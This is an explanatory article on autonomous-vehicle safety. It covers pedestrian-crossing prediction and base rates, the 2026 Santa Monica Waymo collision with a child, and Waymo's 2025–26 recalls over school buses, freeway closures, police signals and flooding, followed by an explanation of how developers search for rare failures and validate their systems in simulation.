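Pedestrians who cross make up more than a quarter of the test examples in PIE and half of those in JAAD's test of predictions one second ahead. Nearly everyone on an ordinary pavement stays on it, so a good score on these tests doesn't imply equally good predictions on the street.

TrajFusionNet+ identifies 88% of the pedestrians who cross in the PIE dataset. Judging from its published scores, it also wrongly flags about 5% of those who don't cross. In a test with 500 pedestrians who cross and 500 who don't, it would raise 440 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so about 95% of its alarms would be correct.

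Now suppose a car passes 1,000 people and only 20 of them step out. The model catches about 18, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, or 49 people. Only about one alarm in four is right, although the model hasn't changed. Its accuracy is 95%, while a program that always predicted "no" would score 98%.

Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for flagging a pedestrian as crossing, but then the model misses more crossers. In synthetic video, a detector in *Unsupervised spiking feature learning for event-based pedestrian crossing detection* (2026) found 72% of crossers with the threshold set to flag 5% of pedestrians who weren't crossing. It found 42% with the threshold set so that at least 90% of its alarms were correct.

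A planner can work with probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions, but the probabilities have to be correct for the street. Training data can distort them. In one version of JAAD, crossers are half of the training examples and 7% of the test examples, according to *A low complexity contextual stacked ensemble-learning approach for pedestrian intent prediction* (2024). A model trained on equal numbers of crossers and non-crossers starts from even odds. If the real odds are 2 to 98, developers can correct its output by multiplying its odds by 2/98. An output of 50% then becomes 2%, and an output of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 7.5%. Under the earlier cost table, the car slows down at the corrected 2%, whereas at the raw 50% it would have stopped for everyone with a phone.

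The correction is easy to make but hard to check. The car in that example should start to slow at a probability of 0.02%, and at that rate it would take about 50,000 pedestrians to see even ten events. PIE's test set has between 508 and 694 examples, depending on how far ahead the model looks. A robotaxi fleet passes 50,000 pedestrians quickly, so its owner could check the correction, but academic researchers with dashcam clips cannot.

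### Do pedestrians and drivers make eye contact?

Observational studies mostly suggest that exchanging glances is not an important way for drivers and pedestrians to communicate, contrary to Brooks's worry about driverless cars in Cambridge. In a 2017 study cited by Vinkestijn and You, more than 90% of pedestrians looked at the approaching car before crossing at crosswalks without a signal, but that doesn't mean they made eye contact with the driver. AlAdawy and colleagues at MIT reported in 2019 that, in typical light, over 90% of people 15 metres away could not tell where a driver was looking, and at 30 metres they could not see the driver at all. Most pedestrians had started to cross before they could have made eye contact.

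Lee, Madigan and colleagues watched 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles in three European countries, and reported in 2021 that hand gestures, flashed headlights and horns seldom played a part. Pedestrians seem to decide what to do mainly from how the car moves, so a robotaxi can communicate a good deal by slowing early and clearly.

The car still has to notice exceptions. A pedestrian standing at a kerb usually wants to cross, but one who waves the car on is letting it go first. Few people do this, so few recordings show it. A police officer's hand signals are rarer still, and the car has to obey them. The useful sign from the person with the phone is that they have not looked up.

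### Santa Monica, 23 January 2026

At about 8:30 on a Friday morning, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queueing in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and ran into the road from behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a tall SUV.

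The Waymo was doing 17 mph in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15-mph zone. It braked but struck her near its front right headlight. She had come from the left, so she had almost crossed its path. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published these preliminary findings on 3 March.

NHTSA's opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency wants to know whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". It asked how Waymo's cars detect school zones and groups of children, but the public copy of Waymo's reply omits the answers. In October, NHTSA also began to review a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, according to *Exceeds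 posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

Waymo reports in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so that collision would have had more than five times the energy. Waymo called the difference a "material safety benefit".

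Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that such a model begins when the child becomes visible, so it leaves out what a careful driver would have done earlier. He considers a child appearing between vehicles an ordinary event at school dropoff. He told Axios, for *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, called on Waymo to release the video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

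William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, defended the car in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He said that Waymo's cars, unlike many people, keep to the speed limit in school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl more. He and Koopman could both be right, since they are comparing the car with different drivers. The Waymo was also well below the limit, though it's unclear from the NTSB's findings whether it was driving slowly as a precaution or was still speeding up after its turn.

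Some arithmetic supports Koopman. Constant braking over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph or less, a reduction of at least 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 mph the squared speed is only 225, so the same braking would have stopped the car before it reached the girl. The human driver in Waymo's model slowed to 14 mph, a reduction of 17² − 14² = 93. If that driver had started at 10 mph, the car would have hit her at less than 3 mph, because 10² − 93 = 7. These estimates assume that the girl came into view at the same distance and that the modelled driver also started at 17 mph. They suggest that a person with slower reactions could have done better than the Waymo by approaching more slowly.

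### People who cannot yet be seen

While the SUV completely hid the girl, the car could only have inferred that a child might be there, however good its object detector was. The advice to slow down beside parked cars relies on the same inference.

One method is to imagine a pedestrian at the edge of every hidden area and choose a speed from which the car could stop if they stepped out. If the car reacts in time *τ*, brakes at a rate *a* and has a distance *d* in which to stop, its speed *v* has to satisfy

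*vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*.

A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop in time from 32 km/h if a hidden pedestrian appears 10 metres ahead, but only from 20 km/h at 5 metres and 10 km/h at 2 metres. Parked cars along a street could hide a pedestrian every few metres, so a car that always prepared for the worst would have to drive very slowly, which is another version of the freezing robot problem.

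The car therefore needs a probability for people it can't see, as it does for the person with the phone. At three in the morning on an empty street, the chance of a child running out from a particular gap may be one in many millions, and the car can keep its speed. Outside a school at drop-off time, the chance might be one in a thousand, about five times the threshold for slowing down in the earlier example.

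In Santa Monica, the visible evidence for the higher figure was a school, a queue of cars, other children and a crossing guard. A detector can find all of these, but the car also has to know that children get out of cars in such queues and run. Developers could write a rule that limits speed near schools at drop-off time, and a low enough limit would probably have prevented this collision. But that rule wouldn't cover an ice-cream van, or a ball that rolls out between two parked cars.

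## What do the robotaxi failures of 2025 and 2026 show?

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls with NHTSA because its cars had passed stopped school buses, driven into flood water, entered freeway construction zones, used closed freeway lanes and, in one case, moved off after a police officer had stopped them by hand. In July 2026, NHTSA also wrote to the developers of driverless cars about vehicles that got in the way of emergency crews.

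Waymo owns all the cars in a recall of this kind. It changes their software or the limits on where they may drive, often before it files anything, without sending them to a workshop. The filings are still useful, because a manufacturer has to describe the defect, the events that revealed it and the remedy. But Waymo writes these descriptions itself, and it left the cause field blank in its filings on school buses, floods and construction zones.

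A car can go wrong at a stopped school bus in several ways, and only the first is purely a failure of perception. It may fail to detect the flashing lights. It may detect them but misinterpret them. It may understand them and still decide to drive on. Or it may be halfway past the bus before the mistake becomes clear, and then fail to recover.

### Stopping for a school bus, then leaving

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until the lights go off and the arm folds back. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of such a bus. It crossed in front of the bus, close to students getting off, then turned left around it and passed the stop arm on the other side, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Because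 Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought it very likely that there had been similar incidents, according to its *PE25013 Open Resume*.

The Austin school district in Texas documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles, and public schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one of the Austin cases, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

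According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), two parts of the software worked badly together. An existing feature keeps the car from obstructing "priority vehicles" such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, added a new method of predicting what other road users intend. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the path.

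As a hypothetical example, suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 30 to obstructing a bus and 10 to driving past one, and let *q* be the estimated probability that the car is in the way. The expected penalty for waiting is 30*q*, which exceeds 10 when *q* is above one third, so the car then drives on. If a new prediction model raises the typical estimate from 10% to 40%, the car starts to pass school buses, even though nobody has changed how it detects them or the penalty for passing them.

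The engineers found the problem in October while investigating a rise in such events. Their update stops the car from prioritizing clearing the way over staying still. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. It filed the recall on 10 December, after its safety board had considered factors including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

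### Why the school bus correction did not hold

Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo's 5 November letter to the Austin school district about the update, according to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some cars were still waiting for the update, so these violations alone are weak evidence that it failed. But Austin officials reported at least three incidents after 17 November, when every car had the update, according to The Washington Times (2025). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

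The district also tried to help Waymo train the cars to stop for its buses. Wired reported on 29 March 2026 that the attempt had failed, and Koopman cites the article as an example of training that did not correct an edge case.

One incident after the update had a different cause from the one in the recall. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three human drivers then went past the bus. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and while it waited, a fourth driver went past. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms,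 and the driver behind it followed.

The software chose cautiously, and a person overruled it by answering its question incorrectly. Five human drivers broke the same law during the same stop, so human driving is a poor standard here. The question also suggests that the software was unsure whether the signals were active, even though the bus had strobing red lights and two extended stop arms, in daylight and clear weather. That doubt is closer to a weakness in perception than to the misjudgement Waymo had corrected in November.

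NHTSA reopened the matter on 6 November 2026 with a recall query covering 2,895 cars, which examines whether an earlier remedy worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo finished the update, but that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential. Waymo responds that it has received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

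A majority after the update need not mean that the update did nothing. The faulty software had been in wide use for about nine weeks by 17 November 2025, and nearly 51 weeks followed before the query. If there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks and 25 in the 51, the weekly rate fell by nearly 80%. But if Waymo's cars really have stopped passing buses since March, all 25 must have happened in the first 17 weeks or so. The rate would then have fallen by only about a third, and most of the improvement would have come from something Waymo changed in the spring. (The counts are invented. A lack of citations also doesn't prove a lack of violations, since the first event that Waymo linked to the fault brought no citation.)

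### Construction zones on the freeway

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones on the freeway, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet got information about closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, said the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge", according to The Washington Times (2026).

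NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's explanation that the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" had not recognised the construction zone. The Bay Area cases are hard to classify because Waymo did not say how many cars made each error. A car that swerves away from a lorry and into a coned-off lane has made a bad decision, whereas one that doesn't recognise the cones as a closure has failed before that stage. Waymo said that the Phoenix cars did not recognise the ramp signs, which could mean that they missed the signs or detected them but didn't understand them.

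Twelve of these 13 entries happened on two days. When a human driver misreads a closure, the next driver usually gets it right. But all the cars in a robotaxi fleet run similar software, so they are likely to repeat one car's mistake until someone intervenes.

Waymo took its cars off freeways again on 19 May and recalled 3,871 of them in June. It said that it had restricted the service voluntarily and told regulators in advance, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. The cars began to return on 25 June. (Hubbard's date for the return, the end of July, is later and may refer to passenger trips in California.)

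The remedy was broader than the one for school buses, covering detection, decision and recovery. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might already be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote assistants do more for a car that had entered a construction zone.

### Closed lanes in the autumn

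The problem returned three months after every car had received the remedy. Rivers reports, citing the new recall documents, that Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company updated the software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars drove into a coned-off construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

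A day after that, a Waymo car met a traffic break. California Highway Patrol officers create one by driving slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, which slows the traffic behind them and opens a gap ahead, usually so a crew can clear debris or an accident. No sign or cone marks it. The car tried to overtake and briefly used the shoulder before the police blocked it. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that he had never heard of a traffic break before he moved to California, but when a patrol car started swerving in front of him, he slowed down and stayed behind it.

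Of the incidents in this period, this is the clearest case in which the right response to a familiar object depends on how the object moves. Drivers sometimes need to give way to a police car with its lights on and sometimes need to go around it. The public record doesn't show whether Waymo's software recognised the patrol car, but recognising it would not have been enough to choose between the two.

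California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active work zones. The order stands until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide a week later, and on 19 November it filed the new recall, which covers 4,488 cars, though it did not yet have a software remedy.

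A car can have excellent perception and still drive where it should not. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo attributes the recall to "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and continue driving in it. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries, which is evidence in the cars' favor. It also stressed, in the school bus case, that the car could still detect and avoid people while it passed the bus. Hogan, who is critical of the cars, also thinks they avoid obstacles well enough that the traffic break would probably not have ended badly.

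However, eleven entries are too few to show that the risk is low. Even if 24% of entries led to a collision, there would be about a 5% chance (0.76<sup>11</sup>) of seeing none in 11. This calculation treats the entries as independent, but those of the three cars at Burlingame were not. Road workers in a closed lane also arrange their work on the assumption that no traffic will come through it.

### An officer hidden from view

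The other recall of 19 November concerns junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car stopped on a police officer's signal but moved again when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

The car had detected the officer and interpreted the signal correctly, which was supposed to be the difficult part. But when the officer disappeared behind an obstacle, the car acted as if the instruction had lapsed. Cruise's car made a similar mistake in 2023, when it drove on after the woman it had just hit dropped out of its sensors' view. In both cases, the software needed to remember something it could no longer detect. That is easy for a person and fairly easy to state as a rule, such as "an officer's signal holds until the officer changes it".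 But a car that followed this rule strictly could wait indefinitely if the officer left without giving a new signal.

### Flood water on a fast road

A flooded road is one of Koopman's examples of a situation far outside the training data. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to drive through, but it only slowed down and still drove in.

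Waymo describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads. It doesn't explain why the road's speed matters. One plausible reason is that stopping in a fast lane risks a rear-end collision, and the software may have balanced that familiar danger against one it couldn't estimate well, since the water's surface doesn't show its depth. Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle but a bad compromise when the water is deep, because the car still ends up in it.

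The recall covered 3,791 cars. The interim remedy did not change this behaviour but kept the cars away from places and weather where they might meet a flood on a fast road. NHTSA acknowledged the recall but required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

### Emergency scenes and the regulator's letter

Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wrote to developers on 8 July 2026 that the agency had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. In the letter, published by NHTSA (2026), he called this a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for inadequate performance by a system in which no part has broken.

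He also wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" He is right about how often they occur. Even if a robotaxi came across one only once in 10,000 miles, Waymo's cars in California would meet about 260 a week at their current mileage. Developers may still have too few examples of a particular arrangement of vehicles, hoses and people, which would make that arrangement an edge case for the car. But at that rate, a lack of examples would be a weak excuse. The same applies to closed lanes, which Waymo calls unusual although road crews close freeway lanes all the time.

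Morrison named no companies and gave no counts, so his letter can't show which operators do worst or which part of the software usually fails. A car that ignores smoke may not have detected it, while one that blocks an ambulance may have perceived the scene correctly but failed to find a way to move aside. Such failures matter more in a driverless car because emergency crews don't bring extra people to move it, as Morrison pointed out in TTNews' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026). His agency plans to define "behavioral competencies" for automated cars, with tests to measure them, before President Trump's term ends. It is also drafting the first major federal guidance for developers since 2017, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*.

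### Comparable failures elsewhere

Other companies' cars have failed in similar ways. In August 2023, a Cruise robotaxi carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine that was responding to an emergency in San Francisco. Cruise said the car had detected the siren and identified the engine promptly, but had trouble predicting its path because the engine was driving in the oncoming lane. In August 2025, Chinese media reported that a Baidu Apollo Go car had fallen into a construction pit in Chongqing and that its passenger was unhurt. The reports did not establish whether the car had detected the pit.

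Waymo drives far more driverless miles in the United States than any other company, so its prominence in the American records is not evidence that its cars are worse than its competitors'. A company with a few hundred cars might go years without meeting a traffic break.

### Where the cars went wrong

| Failure | Events on record | Where the car went wrong | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
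| School buses, before the update was complete | 12 citations linked to the fault | Interpreting and deciding: it stopped or began to stop, misjudged whether it was in the way, and drove on | The causes of the other reported violations |
| School buses, after the update | Total confidential | In one case, the car was unsure about the signals and a remote assistant gave a wrong answer | The causes of nearly all the others |
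| Freeway construction zones, April and May 2026 | 13 entries | Detecting or interpreting closure signs in Phoenix; recognising the zone or deciding between hazards in the Bay Area | How many cars failed in each way |
| Closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | 11 entries | Recovering, because cars continued in the closed lane; the earlier error is unclear | Whether the cars detected the cones |
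| Police hand signals | 1 collision | Deciding: it moved off when it lost sight of the officer | Whether the software still kept track of the officer |
| Flooded roads | 1 entry | Deciding: it detected the water and slowed, but did not stop | Why it preferred to keep going |
| Emergency scenes | No counts published | Any of the four, depending on the scene | Which operators, how often and why |

Only three of these rows rule out missed detection: the early school bus cases, the hand signals and the flood. In all three, the car had the information it needed and acted on it badly. That supports the view that judgement is now weaker than perception, but those rows cover only 14 recorded events, and the explanations come from Waymo. Depending on their causes, the 24 entries into construction zones and closed lanes could shift the evidence toward either perception or judgement.

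### Why do corrections fail to hold?

Koopman speculates that bad habits are hard to train out of end-to-end models, which is one possible explanation. The failed attempt to train the cars with the Austin school district's help fits his idea. The first school bus fault doesn't fit it well, because Waymo's engineers traced the fault to two identifiable functions and began installing a fix within weeks. The incident of 12 January doesn't fit either, since the car stopped and sent a query.

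Koopman also points out that more cars driving more miles in more cities will meet more edge cases. This is a good explanation for failures nobody had seen before, such as the attempt to overtake a traffic break, but a weaker one for failures that recur. The number of cars in Waymo's recalls rose 46%, from 3,067 in December 2025 to 4,488 in November 2026. If a fix had removed 90% of the failures per car, the fleet would have had to grow tenfold for the total to return to its old level. But freeway driving may have grown much faster than the fleet, and Waymo hasn't published how many freeway miles its cars drove before and after the June recall.

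The best-supported explanation is that the corrections were incomplete. A car can pass a stopped school bus because its software calculates that the car is blocking the bus, because the software cannot classify the lights with confidence, or because a person tells the car to go. The November 2025 update addressed the first cause. Failures at closed lanes have at least as many causes. A list of planned closures helps with roadworks announced in advance, but not with cones that a crew puts out an hour early, and neither a list nor a better cone detector helps with a moving patrol car. If four causes each produce a quarter of the incidents, a correction that completely removes one leaves three quarters of them. Koopman's heavy tail therefore also exists within what a regulator or a newspaper would call a single problem.

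Corrections can also create new failures. The feature that kept Waymo's cars from obstructing buses had caused no known trouble until the company changed how the cars predict other road users' behaviour, presumably to make the predictions better. The change then reached thousands of cars within weeks. A correction that works today could fail after a later release, so developers would have to retest every old problem whenever they change anything its correction depends on.

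These explanations can be tested with existing data. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, what part remote assistants had played and how the design had changed since 2020. With those answers, investigators could calculate the rate of failures per encounter for each cause, before and after each update. If Koopman's conjecture is right, the cause that Waymo tried to correct should keep producing failures at nearly the old rate. If the correction was incomplete, failures from that cause should almost stop while failures from other causes continue. If growth is the main reason, failures per encounter should fall even as the total rises.

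## How do developers find and rehearse rare situations?

The Austin school district kept recording violations after Waymo believed it had corrected the fault. Developers want to find such mistakes themselves, ideally before a car makes them in traffic. They search recorded driving for moments that went badly, train on similar ones and test the retrained system in simulation. They also invent situations that no car has recorded.

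### From a bad moment to a new release

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three systems that the company develops together. The Driver is the software that drives the car, the Simulator produces virtual traffic, and the Critic scores the driving on the road and in simulation. Waymo hasn't published how it corrected the car that moved off when it lost sight of a police officer, but its usual cycle would go roughly like this:

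1. The Critic scans recordings of driverless trips and flags the moment when the car moved. Riders and local people can also report it.
2. Engineers search the logs for other stops at which something blocked the car's view of a person directing traffic.
3. Automatic software labels the people, vehicles and lanes in each recording. It can use larger models than a car can carry, and it can look ahead in the recording to see that the officer was there all along.
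4. The developers generate a better response to each event, in this case staying stopped, and train the Driver on it.
5. The new version drives through the events in simulation, with variations such as a longer obstruction, and the Critic checks whether the fault has gone.
6. Waymo releases the new version if its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

A faster cycle runs entirely in simulation and uses reinforcement learning. The Driver tries different actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. Waymo says the Critic examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles, so engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases.

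Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic all derive from one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model, and could share its blind spots, although Waymo argues that a good Critic keeps the Driver from "grading its own homework". If that model has not learned that a patrol car weaving across the lanes means "stay behind me", the Driver may overtake and the Critic may score that as competent driving. Complaints from police and school districts are valuable because they don't depend on the model. Separate software in the car also checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, but it can catch only the errors those checks cover.

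### Mobileye's search for failures it can name

Mobileye's design focuses instead on working out what a failure has in common with others. Its two tools are Meteor, which searches recorded driving, and Genario, which generates synthetic scenes. According to Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), more than 8 million vehicles upload data to the company every day.

A vision-language model first describes each clip in about 120 words and scores the clip for visibility, rarity and complexity. Meteor then takes a failure of the current driving model and proposes a cause. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, the proposed cause is that the model relies on seeing a head, torso and legs, and so gives too little weight to people whose legs are hidden. Meteor searches for clips that match phrases such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood", and runs the driving model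 on them. If the model does significantly worse on these clips than on average, Meteor keeps the explanation and passes the clips on for training. If it doesn't, the original failure was probably bad luck or a wrong label. Where real clips are scarce, Genario produces variations with different shapes, lighting and weather.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua express the aim as

min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>s</sub> E<sub>(x,y)~G(s)</sub>[ℓ(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), *y*)].

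Here *s* is a type of scenario, *G*(*s*) produces examples of it, and ℓ measures the error of the model *f* with weights θ on an example *x* whose correct answer is *y*. Meteor searches for the scenario with the highest average error, and training then reduces that error. The formula does not weight scenarios by how often they occur, so it does not discount a failure to handle a fallen motorcyclist, which would barely affect an ordinary average.

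Taken literally, the formula ignores frequency. A scenario in which the car always fails but which arises once a century would take priority over one in which it fails 90% of the time and which arises daily. The method also needs a right answer for every example, which is easy to supply for "is this a person?" but harder for "should the car go around?". Mobileye's main worked examples, half-hidden pedestrians and low debris on the road, are both detection failures. This may be because such failures are the easiest to check automatically, but it also suggests that perception still has its own long tail. Neither of Mobileye's posts gives a failure rate before and after using Meteor.

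Meteor deliberately leaves out what Mobileye calls "black swans", combinations so unusual that they will hardly ever recur. Any one of them can be safely ignored, but perhaps not all of them together. In Koopman's harder world, all the danger comes from surprises like these. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the long tail "enumerable" with the right tools. Kannan (2026), at Motional, another self-driving company, says in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* that it is impossible to devise a protocol for every edge case because there are far too many.

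### Supervised miles or driverless miles?

Tesla trains its software on data from customers' cars, whose drivers supervise the system and remain legally responsible. The main advantage of this approach is breadth. NHTSA's inquiry into poor visibility covers about 3.2 million Teslas. If we assume that each drives only 10 miles a week with the system on, together they cover 32 million miles a week, nearly as many as Waymo's cars drove in California in the whole third quarter of 2026. They would also cover far more towns and types of road than Waymo's did.

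Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended the use of real driving by saying that simulation "does not capture the long tail of weird things" (quoted in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*). Drivers who supervise the car also help developers find rare situations, because grabbing the wheel marks a moment worth examining.

The same intervention also prevents developers from learning whether the car would have braked half a second later or hit something. Waymo argues that driving without a human reveals situations that supervisors or simulations "might unconsciously smooth over", and calls the step from driver assistance to full autonomy a "false summit". It used to rely heavily on recordings of human driving, but its driverless miles now far exceed them.

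Tesla had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles by July 2026, about as many as Waymo drives in a day, according to Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving*. Tesla's December figure of 10 million autonomous miles may include supervised ones. Tesla's supporters argue that its gap with Waymo won't matter if its software soon generalises well enough to drive anywhere, but Electrek finds no clear evidence that this is happening.

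Waymo and Tesla are both defending advantages they already have. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour a company with a long head start. A large customer fleet is probably the better way to find out which situations occur on the roads, but driverless miles show more about how the whole service handles them. For example, a supervised Tesla could never have revealed that a remote assistant might give the wrong answer about a school bus. If the tail is heavy, driving more miles also helps less than it seems to.

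### Why a replay misleads

Developers can run new software on a recording of a difficult moment to see how the software responds. In the simplest version, called open-loop replay, other road users repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the tested car does.

Suppose a robotaxi was recorded driving past a school at 10 metres per second, with another car 15 metres behind it at the same speed. New, more careful software slows the robotaxi to 8 metres per second. In the replay, the car behind keeps its recorded speed of 10 metres per second, closes the gap at 2 metres per second and hits the robotaxi after 7.5 seconds. Almost any real driver would have slowed down, but the replay counts a crash against the better software.

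A replay can also make software look better than it is. At a four-way stop, the recorded robotaxi may have set off promptly while another driver waited. If the new software hesitates for two seconds, a real driver would probably go first, but the recorded driver still waits, so the hesitation appears harmless.

In closed-loop simulation, models control the other road users and make them react to the tested car. The simulator moves every vehicle forward a fraction of a second, gives the tested car's software the new view of the scene, lets it choose an action, and repeats. This makes reinforcement learning possible, because the software can learn from the consequences of its actions.

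The result then depends on how realistic the simulated drivers are. A pushy car looks safe if they always give way, and a car that freezes looks sensible if they never do. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that simulators based on fixed rules can't reproduce complicated interactions between people. It also reports that many simulators that learn from data work only over short periods, such as eight seconds, though a negotiation in a narrow street can easily last longer.

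### Making danger common and correcting for it

Even a perfect simulator would spend nearly all its time on uneventful driving. Importance sampling avoids this by making dangerous events more frequent in the simulation and then giving each resulting crash a smaller weight.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles, and the tested car crashes in 1% of these encounters, so its true crash rate from cut-ins is one per million miles. The developers make cut-ins 1,000 times as frequent, at one every 10 miles, and they count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash.

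| | Ordinary simulation | Simulation with more cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Miles simulated | 100 million | 100,000 |
| Dangerous cut-ins | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Crashes | 100 | 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.001 |
| Weighted crashes | 100 | 0.1 |
| Estimated crash rate | 1 per million miles | 1 per million miles |

Both simulations produce 100 crashes, enough for a typical error of about 10%, but the second needs a thousandth of the miles. In general, if *p*(*x*) is the real probability of a sequence of events *x* and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the altered simulation, the estimate from *n* tests is

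crash rate ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *I*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) × *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)/*q*(*x*<sub>i</sub>),

where *I* is 1 if the test ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The method works only if every sequence that could cause a crash has some chance of appearing in the simulation. It also needs the right value of *p*. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the developers think, the estimate will be half the true rate.

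Traffic adds another difficulty because the weight for a whole drive is the product of the weights for each manoeuvre. If a simulation doubles the probability of 20 manoeuvres in a row, a drive with all of them has a weight of 1/2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. Other drives have much larger weights, so a few of them can dominate the estimate.

Feng, Sun and colleagues found a way to control this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023). In their simulations, the surrounding vehicles behave normally nearly all the time, and a neural network selects which of them should do something dangerous, when, and with what probability. The network is hard to train because most moments contain no danger and give it nothing to learn from, a problem Liu and Feng discuss further in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024). "Dense" learning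 deletes these uninformative moments from the training data and joins up the rest. In one experiment, the researchers deleted 99.3% of the time steps and the network learned to cause crashes, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning on the full data made no progress.

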